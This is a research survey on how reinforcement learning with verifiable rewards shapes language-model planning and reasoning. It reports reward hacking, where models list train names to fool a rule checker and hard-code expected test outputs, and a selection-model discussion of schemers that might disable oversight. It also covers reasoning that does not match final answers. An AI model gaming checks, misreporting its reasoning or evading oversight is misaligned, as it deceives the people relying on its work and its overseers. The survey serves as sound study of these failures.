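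Training appeared to have two overlapping phases. In the first, the model quickly became more confident about execution tokens. In the second, it used a wider variety of planning phrases, while its answers grew longer and more accurate. The first phase was short or absent in stronger models, as expected if they could already calculate reliably. Removing a random 30% of the planning phrases did not change the shape of the curves.

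The selection method makes it hard to tell what the second phase consists of. It selects phrases that are common in successful answers, which can include stock phrases that contribute nothing. It doesn't compare successes with failures or test whether removing a phrase lowers accuracy. Longer answers also contain more phrases, which may by itself raise the measured variety.

In a separate analysis, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort failed attempts by cause. Planning errors declined more than other errors in every model they tested, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Base the other errors didn't decline at all. This is more direct evidence that planning improves, although it depends on GPT-4o's judgement of why an attempt failed. Wang and colleagues also gave extra weight to planning tokens in training, which improved most of their results.

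*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* examines whether the reasoning itself gets better. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts has both a right answer and a correct chain of thought, meaning written reasoning that is accurate and complete. The paper's theorem makes two assumptions. Correct reasoning must lead to the right answer with a higher probability, $a$, than flawed reasoning does, $b$. The group must also be large enough for its average and standard deviation to be stable. If a fraction $p_c$ of rollouts reason correctly, the expected GRPO advantages are

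$$\frac{(1-p_c)(a-b)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for correct reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p_c\,(a-b)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for flawed reasoning}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p_c = 0.2$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, these are +0.97 and −0.24. Correct reasoning comes out ahead even though 57% of the successes contain flawed reasoning.

The same algebra applies to any feature that is more common in successes. The paper substitutes "long" for "correct" to explain why answers get longer during training. Rollouts with the harmless "Great" that tends to follow a good method would also have a positive expected advantage, although training would not favor the word itself. Training teaches a feature only if the feature causes success. Correct reasoning plausibly does, but the argument assumes this and the theorem doesn't prove it. The paper also concedes that a model's biases from pretraining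 may lead it to correct answers through incorrect reasoning, which training could reinforce.

In the experiments, a smaller model judged the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B before and after DAPO training. On two AIME competitions, the base model caught up with the trained model over many attempts when only the answers counted, but the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts when the reasoning counted too. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, another mathematics competition, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics questions.

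The researchers also repeated the DAPO training and found that the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the start. The 8-billion-parameter judge assessed each solution several times, and the AIME result held even when every assessment had to be favourable. But the measure counts incomplete reasoning as incorrect, so a model that had only learned to write out more of its steps would score higher without getting better at choosing them.

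### Sharpening old skills and combining them

Many researchers hold that RLVR mainly sharpens a model, making it more likely to use solutions it could already produce. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through 13 training checkpoints on school arithmetic. Single-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, was already 94.5% at the first checkpoint and rose to 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of 128, so the range of solvable problems didn't narrow here.

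Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes for one type of mistake scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, with no clear trend. Other probes could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones using activations at the final answer, with a score of 0.93, but could hardly do so using activations during the reasoning. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output without changing how it represents errors.

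The study is careful, but its question is narrow. The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the study can't detect earlier changes. Accuracy improved by only 3.3 points, so there is little improvement to explain. A probe for planted arithmetic mistakes also doesn't measure whether the model has become better at choosing its steps.

New combinations of skills are a better test of planning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) defines skills as reusable primitives, the basic operations a reasoning task requires. A model could perform each one and still be unable to combine them in an unfamiliar order.

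*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on chains of three functions, such as $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, and tested them on unseen chains of two to eight. Models trained with reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning scored about 40 points higher on average than models that were only fine-tuned. The difference was much smaller on combinations seen in training, so memorizing particular chains can't explain most of it. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems improved accuracy on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after training on pairs, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%.

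*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for the weaker results of fine-tuning. When fine-tuned models got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced a structure they had seen in training. Rewards for the final output don't require the model to match the structure of any one demonstration.

These results support the argument for planning, but they only test whether models can extend a known kind of plan, because the new tasks use the same operations as the training tasks and link them in the same way. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) found that models rarely learned to combine basic skills into long plans if pretraining contained only the skills. Adding a small amount of long-plan data to pretraining helped, which fits the premise that a model must sample a strategy before rewards can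 strengthen it.

### Agents that act over many turns

The strongest evidence against pure sharpening comes from agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a set of documents. They counted how many test questions the model could answer at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, for example to find a film's director and then the director's nationality.

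| 100 test questions of each kind | Untrained | Fine-tuned on demonstrations | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the sequential questions, the GRPO-trained model solved five that the untrained model never did and lost one, a difference that could easily be chance. A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has only a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, so two runs of the same model would produce different lists of solved questions. On mathematics, which the GRPO training didn't include, the model gained three problems and lost three. The contrast with fine-tuning is clearer. The GRPO-trained model solved nine sequential questions that the fine-tuned model missed, while the fine-tuned model solved one that the GRPO-trained model missed.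 However, the fine-tuning demonstrations were built from the dataset's annotations, so the comparison may reflect their quality as well as the difference between imitation and reward.

Zhai and colleagues found that training mostly shifted probability among strategies the model already used, toward those that more often led to correct answers. Such a shift can still make the model more capable. If training doubles the probability of each of 20 necessary actions, the whole sequence becomes about a million times more likely. The untrained model could have taken each of these actions, but no practical number of attempts would have produced all 20 together.

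Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that on four tests, including programming and database queries, trained agents stayed ahead of untrained ones as the number of attempts grew. The advantage shrank when the agents had fewer turns, and on some tasks the untrained agents did better.

They then placed both models in identical situations and scored each model's next action. In the programming test, the score was the share of unit tests the code passed. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling through holes in the ice, they could calculate the exact value of every move. They also created situations in which the previous action was a mistake.

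| Share of situations in which the trained model acted better | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Just after a mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |

Starting just after a mistake, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model. In FrozenLake, the trained model completed 51.3% and the untrained model 38.6%. Training improved recovery more than it improved the typical step. During the programming run, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33, while the average score of single steps fell by 0.10.

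This pattern is consistent with how outcome rewards assign credit. When a mistake leaves a fraction $\lambda$ of the chance of success, a correct step has a task-advantage ratio of $1/\lambda$. If better recovery raises $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.9, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.1. Avoiding mistakes then improves the chance of success by less, so outcome rewards reinforce careful first steps less strongly. The step scores may also undervalue good planning in the programming test, because code that helps locate a problem may pass few unit tests.

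Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, found a similar improvement in multiplication. They trained models to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, then tested them on three-digit numbers multiplied by numbers of up to nine digits. On the hardest problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning was right 34% of the time, while one fine-tuned on examples of self-correction was never right. Both models' first attempts got worse as the numbers grew, but the reinforcement-learning model kept rejecting 40% to 60% of its wrong answers and trying again, while the fine-tuned model almost stopped doing this.

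If a model's attempts are right 20% of the time, and it keeps every right answer, rejects half the wrong ones, and tries again after each rejection, its final answer is right $0.2/(1 - 0.8 \times 0.5) = 33\%$ of the time. Deciding when to try again is a planning strategy, and here it transferred to harder problems than those in training, though only within multiplication.

Rewarding only outcomes can be enough, even for long tasks. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way on only 90 tasks reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a test of agents that operate everyday apps. The paper attributes this result to getting a useful mix of successes and failures and to limiting how far the policy drifted. The same approach improved performance on software repair.

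### From planning to pursuing goals

All the experiments above measured performance on assigned tasks, or features of the text and actions that produced it. They are therefore evidence about planning within a task, which means choosing steps toward a result that the prompt asks for. A general disposition to pursue goals would mean trying to bring about some outcome across many situations, including ones where nobody has asked for it. Of the behaviors tested, recovery after a mistake comes closest to persistence, but the task still specified the goal in those tests. To detect a general disposition, researchers would have to observe what a model does when its instructions end, change or conflict with a goal that training rewarded.

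The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed, addresses the step from one to the other. It treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, meaning whatever inside the model produces its behaviour. A pattern is more likely to shape the deployed model if the actions it causes in training lead to its own selection. In a follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes three kinds of pattern that training could favour:

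- Fitness-seekers aim at reward, or at influence over the deployed model, for its own sake.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as pleasing the user.

At their most successful, all three behave identically in training. If two patterns give every token the same probability in every training situation, they produce the same rollouts and earn the same rewards, so the reward doesn't favor either one. Which one grows then depends on other factors, such as which was stronger in the starting model. Better planning would help all three, so a finding that RLVR improves planning doesn't indicate which of them a model has. They would behave differently in deployment, where a schemer might disable oversight and a kludge probably wouldn't pursue any plan so unlike its training.

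Mallen accepts Habryka's objection that the model leaves out reflection. An AI system that reasons about its own aims might change them in ways that selection during training doesn't explain, and Mallen thinks this could be the main cause of AI motivations. Mallen also expects motivations to keep changing during deployment as systems gain memory and communicate with each other, much as culture shapes human motives.

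In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to imitate characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, rewarding correct answers could make the Assistant a better planner without giving it a new goal of its own. Whether it would use that skill for ends nobody assigned would depend partly on the kind of character that training had brought out.

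## Reasoning text that is reinforced but not used

Better planning often comes with longer written reasoning, but a model can also write reasoning that it doesn't need. Some of this reasoning never affects the answer. Some became more common because it helped earlier in training, and stayed after the model learned to do without it. However, some text that looks meaningless to a reader still improves the model's answers.

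Reading a passage of reasoning can't show whether the model used it, so researchers delete the text, cut it short, shuffle it or replace it, and check whether the answer changes. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) also tests paraphrases. If a paraphrase with the same meaning breaks the reasoning, the model was relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words.

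### The loan-application experiment

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Caleb Biddulph, 2025) proposes that much of the reasoning in trained models is a leftover, like an organ that has lost its use but not disappeared. Biddulph had previously assumed that training would make every token useful. In the revised account, written reasoning competes with internal reasoning, which happens within a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers). Early in training, writing out the right reason may help the model reach the right answer. If the model later learns to find the answer in one pass, writing the reason no longer earns more reward, and the style of reasoning stays roughly as it was at that point.

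The main evidence comes from an artificial task in *Do models say what they learn?*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write an analysis of a loan application and then approve or reject it. The applicants were American or Canadian with equal probability, and the correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its answers, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly while restating the application, and never gave it as a reason.

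Biddulph predicted that the trained model could apply the rule without writing any analysis. Arditi tested this by forcing the answer to begin with the recommendation.

| Condition | Recommendations that follow the rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, then recommendation | 99.5% |
| Immediate recommendation, original prompt | 73.6% |
| Immediate recommendation, prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning | 81.3% |

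Guessing would score 50%, so the model kept between 48% and 63% of its margin over guessing. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format. The format may well explain some of the loss, but the error rate rose from 1 in 200 to almost 1 in 5 even under the more favourable prompt.

A different intervention, however, suggests that the model does use its reasoning. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, and kept the original reasoning. If the model took its answer straight from the application, every recommendation should have flipped, but about 85% stayed the same. When the model could add to the original reasoning before answering, 75% still stayed the same.

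The reasoning influenced the answer because it was slanted. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the model described the Canadian's $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern and the American's as suggesting a high risk of default. A commenter on the post suggested that the model settles on an answer before it writes, and that the slanted text then works as a cache, a stored copy that is easier to consult than one word in the application. Arditi agreed.

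Deleting the reasoning shows how well the model can do without it, while swapping the nationality shows what the model relies on when the reasoning is there. In the loan task, the model could often do without the reasoning but normally used it when it was there.

### Is correlation with reward enough?

Biddulph argues that training can reinforce a pattern because it has been correlated with right answers, even if it didn't cause them. This is true of a single rollout or a small batch. On average, though, credit for everything except a token's own causal effect cancels, so a correlation that comes from the question or from other tokens doesn't consistently make the pattern more or less likely.

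The slanted loan analyses did affect the model's decisions. Suppose that early in training the model is equally likely to write a favourable or an unfavourable analysis of a Canadian applicant, and that it approves the loan 80% of the time after a favourable analysis and 20% of the time after an unfavourable one. These are the success rates of methods A and B in the earlier example, so the favourable analysis gets the same average push as method A, 0.15.

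Now suppose that in a fraction $m$ of cases the model ignores its analysis and correctly approves the applicant on nationality alone. The analysis then makes a difference only in the remaining cases, and the average push is

$$0.15\,(1-m)$$

The push falls to 0.075 when $m$ is 50% and to 0.0015 when $m$ is 99%. At that point training barely rewards the favourable analysis, but it puts no pressure on the model to remove it either. How common the analysis ends up depends on how far its probability rose before the direct route took over, which is the race Biddulph describes.

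High accuracy also stops most of the updates. At 99.5% accuracy, about 96% of groups of eight contain only correct answers, so training has few chances to remove any of the text, whether useful or not.

Biddulph also supports the correlation claim with a result from Arditi and colleagues, who tried several loan-approval rules based on attributes such as education or net income. Before training, they measured whether the model was right more often when it gave the relevant attribute as a reason. Training tended to make the reason more common if it had been associated with higher accuracy, and rarer if it had been associated with lower accuracy. The changes were modest, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their automatic judge did not reliably identify when an attribute counted as a reason.

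But these correlations are probably causal. An analysis that treats a surplus as a good sign leads to the right recommendation if the rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, but to the wrong one if the rule is to approve only those with a negative net income. The model trained on the second rule learned to write that deficits were negligible and surpluses dangerously small, which are bad reasons but led to the rewarded answer.

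Text that has never had any effect can still become more common through chance, updates to shared parameters, or a bias in the algorithm. It may also have been common before training. The loan model hardly ever gave nationality as a reason at the start, and Arditi and colleagues point out that training can't easily reinforce a reason that never appears.

### Greenblatt's objection

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive if training strongly penalized length and based rewards purely on outcomes, and if test inputs resembled those in training. He suspected that Biddulph's other examples did not meet at least one of these conditions. One came from a model that Greenblatt thought had faced unfamiliar inputs, and another from a model whose training also penalized some of its reasoning text. Models such as DeepSeek-R1, which had no length penalty,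 would learn to reason at excessive length.

Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably fix the problem, and had said so in a footnote. Biddulph expected the penalty to remove the reasoning altogether in the loan task, but added that it is technically a form of process supervision, which rewards how a model reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. Biddulph also questioned whether the model in the first example had faced unfamiliar inputs, since training and testing seemed to use the same environment.

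A simple calculation supports Greenblatt's claim about length. Without a penalty, a useless 200-token passage has a true advantage of zero. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, its advantage is −0.1, so training pushes against it. Training also pushes against a useful passage of that length if the passage raises the success rate by less than 10 points. In GRPO, even a tiny penalty has a large effect once the model always succeeds. If eight correct rollouts differ only in length, dividing by the standard deviation scales the small differences in reward up to advantages of around 1.

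The loan experiment meets Greenblatt's other conditions fairly well. The applications were like those in training, and the reward didn't depend on the content of the analysis. But the reward included a bonus for putting reasoning between the required tags, and the settings included a penalty for drifting from the original model. The bonus and the penalty would both help preserve an analysis that the model no longer needed. Neither Greenblatt nor Biddulph reported a run with a length penalty, so their shared prediction remains untested in this task.

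### Forty tasks, with and without reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested the role of reasoning on a wider range of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from REASONING GYM, including geometry, matrix manipulation and small sudokus, and measured two properties of its reasoning.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the text. The researchers cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, force an answer, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer the model originally gave. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full text, and average over all the cut-off points:

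$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how far apart two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. A score near 0 means that cutting the reasoning short barely changes the answer.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the text is clear enough for someone else to use. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer and give the remaining reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

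Training raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points reliably improved on both measures. Gains in accuracy correlated much more strongly with gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57) than with gains in causal importance (0.17, not statistically significant).

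A low CIR score doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning. If the first 5% of the text determines the answer, at most 5% of the cut-off points can add to the score, even though that opening was essential. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with separate models trained to answer without reasoning.

On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason scored 5.3 points lower on average than the models trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, they scored 18 points higher. This comparison is better evidence than forcing a trained model to skip its reasoning, because the direct-answer models were trained in the format used for the test. It shows that a 3-billion-parameter model can learn many of these tasks just as well without writing out reasoning first. Where the reasoning also has low causal importance, the simplest explanation is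 that it contributes little to performance.

Falling scores fit Biddulph's account, in which the model stops using the reasoning text as it learns a shortcut. But many tasks began with low scores that rarely improved, which suggests that the model never used its reasoning much on those tasks. On matrix manipulation, for instance, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan or a partial restatement of the instructions.

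Useful reasoning was possible on some of these tasks, but the model seldom found it. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores near zero and first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. Without this step, accuracy levelled off at about 30% and causal importance fell to about 0.05. With larger sets of fine-tuning examples, accuracy reached about 50% to 63% and causal importance rose to about 0.4. A model that starts with poor reasoning can therefore learn a shortcut before it samples any useful reasoning.

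### Tasks that need the text

Written reasoning can become unnecessary only if the model can do the same work internally. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that this internal work is limited, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and can carry out only so many steps in sequence. To do more, the model has to write tokens and read them back. On tasks that require many dependent steps, replacing the reasoning with filler lowers accuracy to what a fixed number of passes can achieve, however the model was trained.

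One experiment tested small transformers on a task equivalent to tracking an object through a series of rotations, with 60 possible final positions. Models that wrote down each intermediate position were always right. With filler in place of those positions, accuracy was between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models still depended on their written reasoning after reinforcement learning on final answers. On sequences of 32 rotations, they scored 71% to 80% with their reasoning and under 2% without it.

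The loan rule is at the other extreme, since the model only has to look up one word. Competition mathematics is closer to the rotation task. When He and colleagues replaced the reasoning of four open models with filler, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024. Models trained with GRPO showed the same pattern, whether their rewards were correct or random.

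Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that outcome rewards can bring back reasoning in a mode meant to skip it. Qwen3 models have a mode that skips the usual long reasoning, but they can still reason within the answer. After GRPO training on mathematics in this mode, the 8-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common. Accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%.

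To check that the revived reasoning mattered, Zhu and colleagues identified a small part of the model's internal activity that distinguishes its two modes. Resetting that part to its values in the original model removed 75% of the improvement. Yu and colleagues' direct-answer models couldn't reason in writing in a comparable way, and on many tasks they didn't need to.

Even when a model needs its reasoning as a whole, much of the text may be unnecessary. He et al. found that shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Erasing all the reasoning removes that sentence along with any digressions, so this test can't show that every passage contributed.

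### Is illegible reasoning an accident?

Some models write reasoning that drifts into unrelated words, fragments and several languages at once. One explanation is that training reinforced these tokens by accident. STAPO's results suggest that a stray token in a correct answer can receive an unusually large update. If this explanation is right, removing the illegible text should not hurt the model's performance.

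Reasoning text can be useful without being readable. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trained models to reason in abstract tokens with no meaning in any human language. Shuffling the reasoning lowered performance both before and after reinforcement learning, so the order of the tokens mattered. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on reasoning unrelated to the accompanying problems. These models performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. GRPO then raised accuracy without making the reasoning more valid. However, training on such text might help in ways that don't require the model to use it when answering.

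The evidence from large reasoning models has become weaker. An experiment on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had found that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote gibberish. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated it in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, changing only the company that ran the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no answer scored above 5, whereas many had scored above 7 in the original. The more legible version was also more accurate, and the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish. Much of R1's illegible text therefore probably came from faulty deployment rather than from training.

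The original experiments also included a test in which Alibaba's QwQ had its reasoning cut off where it first became illegible and was forced to answer. Wrong answers rose by 36%. The experiments' author accepts the criticism of the R1 results but still finds this result interesting, and tentatively thinks that QwQ's results depend less than R1's on which company runs the model.

The loss of accuracy suggests that the illegible text was useful, but the cut also removed everything after that point, including any readable steps and any statement of the answer, which could explain the loss. Cutting ordinary reasoning short also lowers accuracy. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME 2024, the model answered only 33% of the problems correctly, and the kept half already stated the answer in 38% of cases.

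Another result from the original experiments suggests that illegible text gives no special benefit. Across 100 attempts at each question, the legibility of QwQ's reasoning had almost no correlation with whether its answer was correct (0.06). This would be expected if the illegible text were harmless noise, but also if it helped as much as ordinary prose. A better test would replace only the illegible passages, keep the readable text that follows, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing readable passages of the same length.

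## Flawed reasoning and unwanted habits in correct answers

A correct answer can contain text the model doesn't use, wrong reasoning that it does use, or a shortcut that works only on the training problems. Sampling more rollouts averages out credit gained by luck, but not credit for a shortcut that raises the reward in training.

### A shortcut that works only in training

Suppose a model can approach each problem in two ways. A sound method succeeds on 60% of all problems, while a shortcut succeeds on 70% of training problems but only 20% of new ones. If the model uses the shortcut in a fraction $q$ of its rollouts, its success rate in training is $0.6 + 0.1q$. The shortcut's true advantage is then $0.7 - (0.6 + 0.1q) = 0.1(1-q)$, and the average push on its logit is

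$$0.1\,q(1-q)$$

This stays positive until the shortcut has taken over completely.

| Share of rollouts using the shortcut | Success in training | Success on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 56% |
| 50% | 65% | 40% |
| 90% | 69% | 24% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy rises by 8 points in training and falls by 32 points on new problems. A developer who tested only on held-out problems of the training kind would see only the improvement. With 16 rollouts, training could still shift toward the sound method by chance, since it takes about 400 to distinguish a 10-point difference from noise. With thousands, the shift to the shortcut becomes nearly certain. A perfect critic wouldn't prevent this shift, because it would give the shortcut the same positive advantage.

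In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) produced a shortcut of this kind in a controlled experiment. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". An ordinary checker tests only whether the output labels those trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, even though such a list can't classify any other train.

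Two copies of one model were trained with the same recipe but different checkers. One checker used the original names, while the other renamed the trains and cars first, so that a rule about red cars still worked but a list of names didn't. With the ordinary checker, a gap between the two scores opened partway through training and kept widening. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

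Helff and colleagues also found the shortcut in released models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Across all the models they tested, it appeared 40 times in the ten easier levels of the puzzle and 458 times in the ten harder ones. This is the pattern we would expect from the true advantage, because finding a real rule gets harder as the puzzles grow, while listing names works at any level. Models without RLVR, such as GPT-4o, never used the shortcut, but they differ from GPT-5 in too many ways for that comparison to be strong evidence.

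A shortcut's initial frequency doesn't determine whether training will amplify it. In one of the coding environments in *SimHack* (2026), many rollouts passed the example tests without solving the problem. Most of these contained ordinary faulty code, and far fewer hard-coded the expected outputs, but hard-coding came to dominate. One hard-coded program returned 580986 for a 5-by-5 grid and 0 for any size not among its examples. A likely reason for the shift is that a faulty program passes by luck, in a way specific to its problem, whereas copying the expected outputs works on every problem that displays them. Hard-coding therefore has a larger advantage and receives credit from many prompts.

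### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Correct answers with flawed reasoning are common in mathematics too. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had Claude judge the reasoning in 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flaws in 26.28% of the correct responses. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest number of weighings that will identify the counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins and draws conclusions from which side is heavier, although the two sides would differ in weight even if all the coins were genuine. It then answers 2, which is correct.

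The PROF method uses a process reward model, which grades individual steps, to discard correct responses with poorly rated reasoning. Discarding half of the correct responses this way removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from discarding at random, so the grades help only moderately. The share of correct responses with flawed reasoning fell from 26% to about 18%.

Ye and colleagues argue that flawed successes bias the gradient. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the model reasons validly and $\epsilon$ the chance that flawed reasoning still gives the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is

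$$\alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)$$

If $\epsilon$ is fixed, the gradient is $(1-\epsilon)\nabla\alpha$, which is slightly weaker but still points toward valid reasoning. As with method B in the earlier example, the failures outweigh the lucky successes, so luck alone doesn't produce the bias.

The problem arises when some kinds of flawed reasoning succeed more often than others, so that the model can raise $\epsilon$ as well as $\alpha$:

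$$\nabla J = (1-\epsilon)\,\nabla\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\nabla\epsilon$$

The second term reinforces flawed reasoning that happens to work. Its weight is $1-\alpha$, which is 0.1 on a problem where the model reasons validly 90% of the time and 0.95 on one where it does so 5% of the time. Shortcuts are therefore most likely to be reinforced on hard problems. This fits the earlier account of when training favors correct steps, which also depends on how much better those steps perform than the alternatives.

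### Hard problems that stay hard

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, May 2026) examined mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. The model's accuracy on some of these problems rose smoothly during GRPO training. On others, it produced correct rollouts and so received positive rewards, but it still solved them less than 10% of the time when its validation score levelled off. Chen, He and Zhao call these problems unlearnable. To reduce noise, they counted only problems that fell into the same category in three separate runs.

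| Share of hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| Unlearnable despite correct rollouts | 30.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% |
| No correct rollout in at least one run | 23.5% | 37.7% | 47.2% |

Chen and colleagues first tested whether too few successes explained the unlearnable problems. They sampled 32 rollouts per problem and kept eight, of which exactly one was correct, reusing earlier successes when necessary. The gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. It also remained when they trained on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64, loosened the clipping limit, or removed the penalty for drifting from the original model.

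GPT-5-mini then graded the reasoning in correct rollouts from 0 to 5. At the start of training, its grades were much lower on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones. The gap widened because reasoning improved on the learnable problems but stayed poor on many of the unlearnable ones. Training only on easy and learnable problems didn't improve reasoning on the unlearnable ones either.

One of these rollouts is an attempt to find the volume of the region where $|x+y+z|+|x+y-z| \leq 8$ and all three coordinates are at least zero. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. The model instead describes a square, two of whose corners have negative coordinates, calculates its area as $16^2 = 256$, and multiplies by one eighth "of the area of the unit cube", which also gives 32.

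Rewarding such a rollout teaches the model little that could help on its next attempt. If various kinds of muddled reasoning each reach the right answer 5% of the time, none of their steps has a true advantage, so on average training doesn't make them more or less likely, however many rollouts there are. Answering 32 does have an advantage, but only on this problem. Memorizing such answers would explain why, in longer runs, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while validation performance fell.

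Luck can't be the whole explanation, since fine-tuning on correct responses from another model didn't close the gap either. Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to flawed internal representations. They found that gradients from correct rollouts on unlearnable problems had little in common with those from other problems, so progress on the other problems didn't carry over. Training on similar problems and simpler subproblems written by GPT-5 barely helped with the originals, even though the model learned the subproblems easily. Part of the low similarity could be noise, because an average over fewer correct rollouts is less precise. Models with additional pretraining on 20 billion tokens had more similar gradients on hard problems, but this comparison didn't test whether the problems became learnable. All the models were small, so larger ones may have fewer or different unlearnable problems.

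### Answers that contradict their own reasoning

Sometimes the reasoning doesn't match the answer. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, with a reward based on whether its final answer was right. In one response, the model derives $X = -11$ and then puts 10 in the answer box. They used another language model to compare the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer on 500 questions from each of five tests.

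The share of responses in which the written reasoning and the final answer disagreed rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Over the whole run, the share of responses that were correct but inconsistent rose from 2% to 6%, while accuracy rose from 51% to 54%. In the comparison of the original and final models, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly all the net gain therefore came from correct answers that the written reasoning didn't support.

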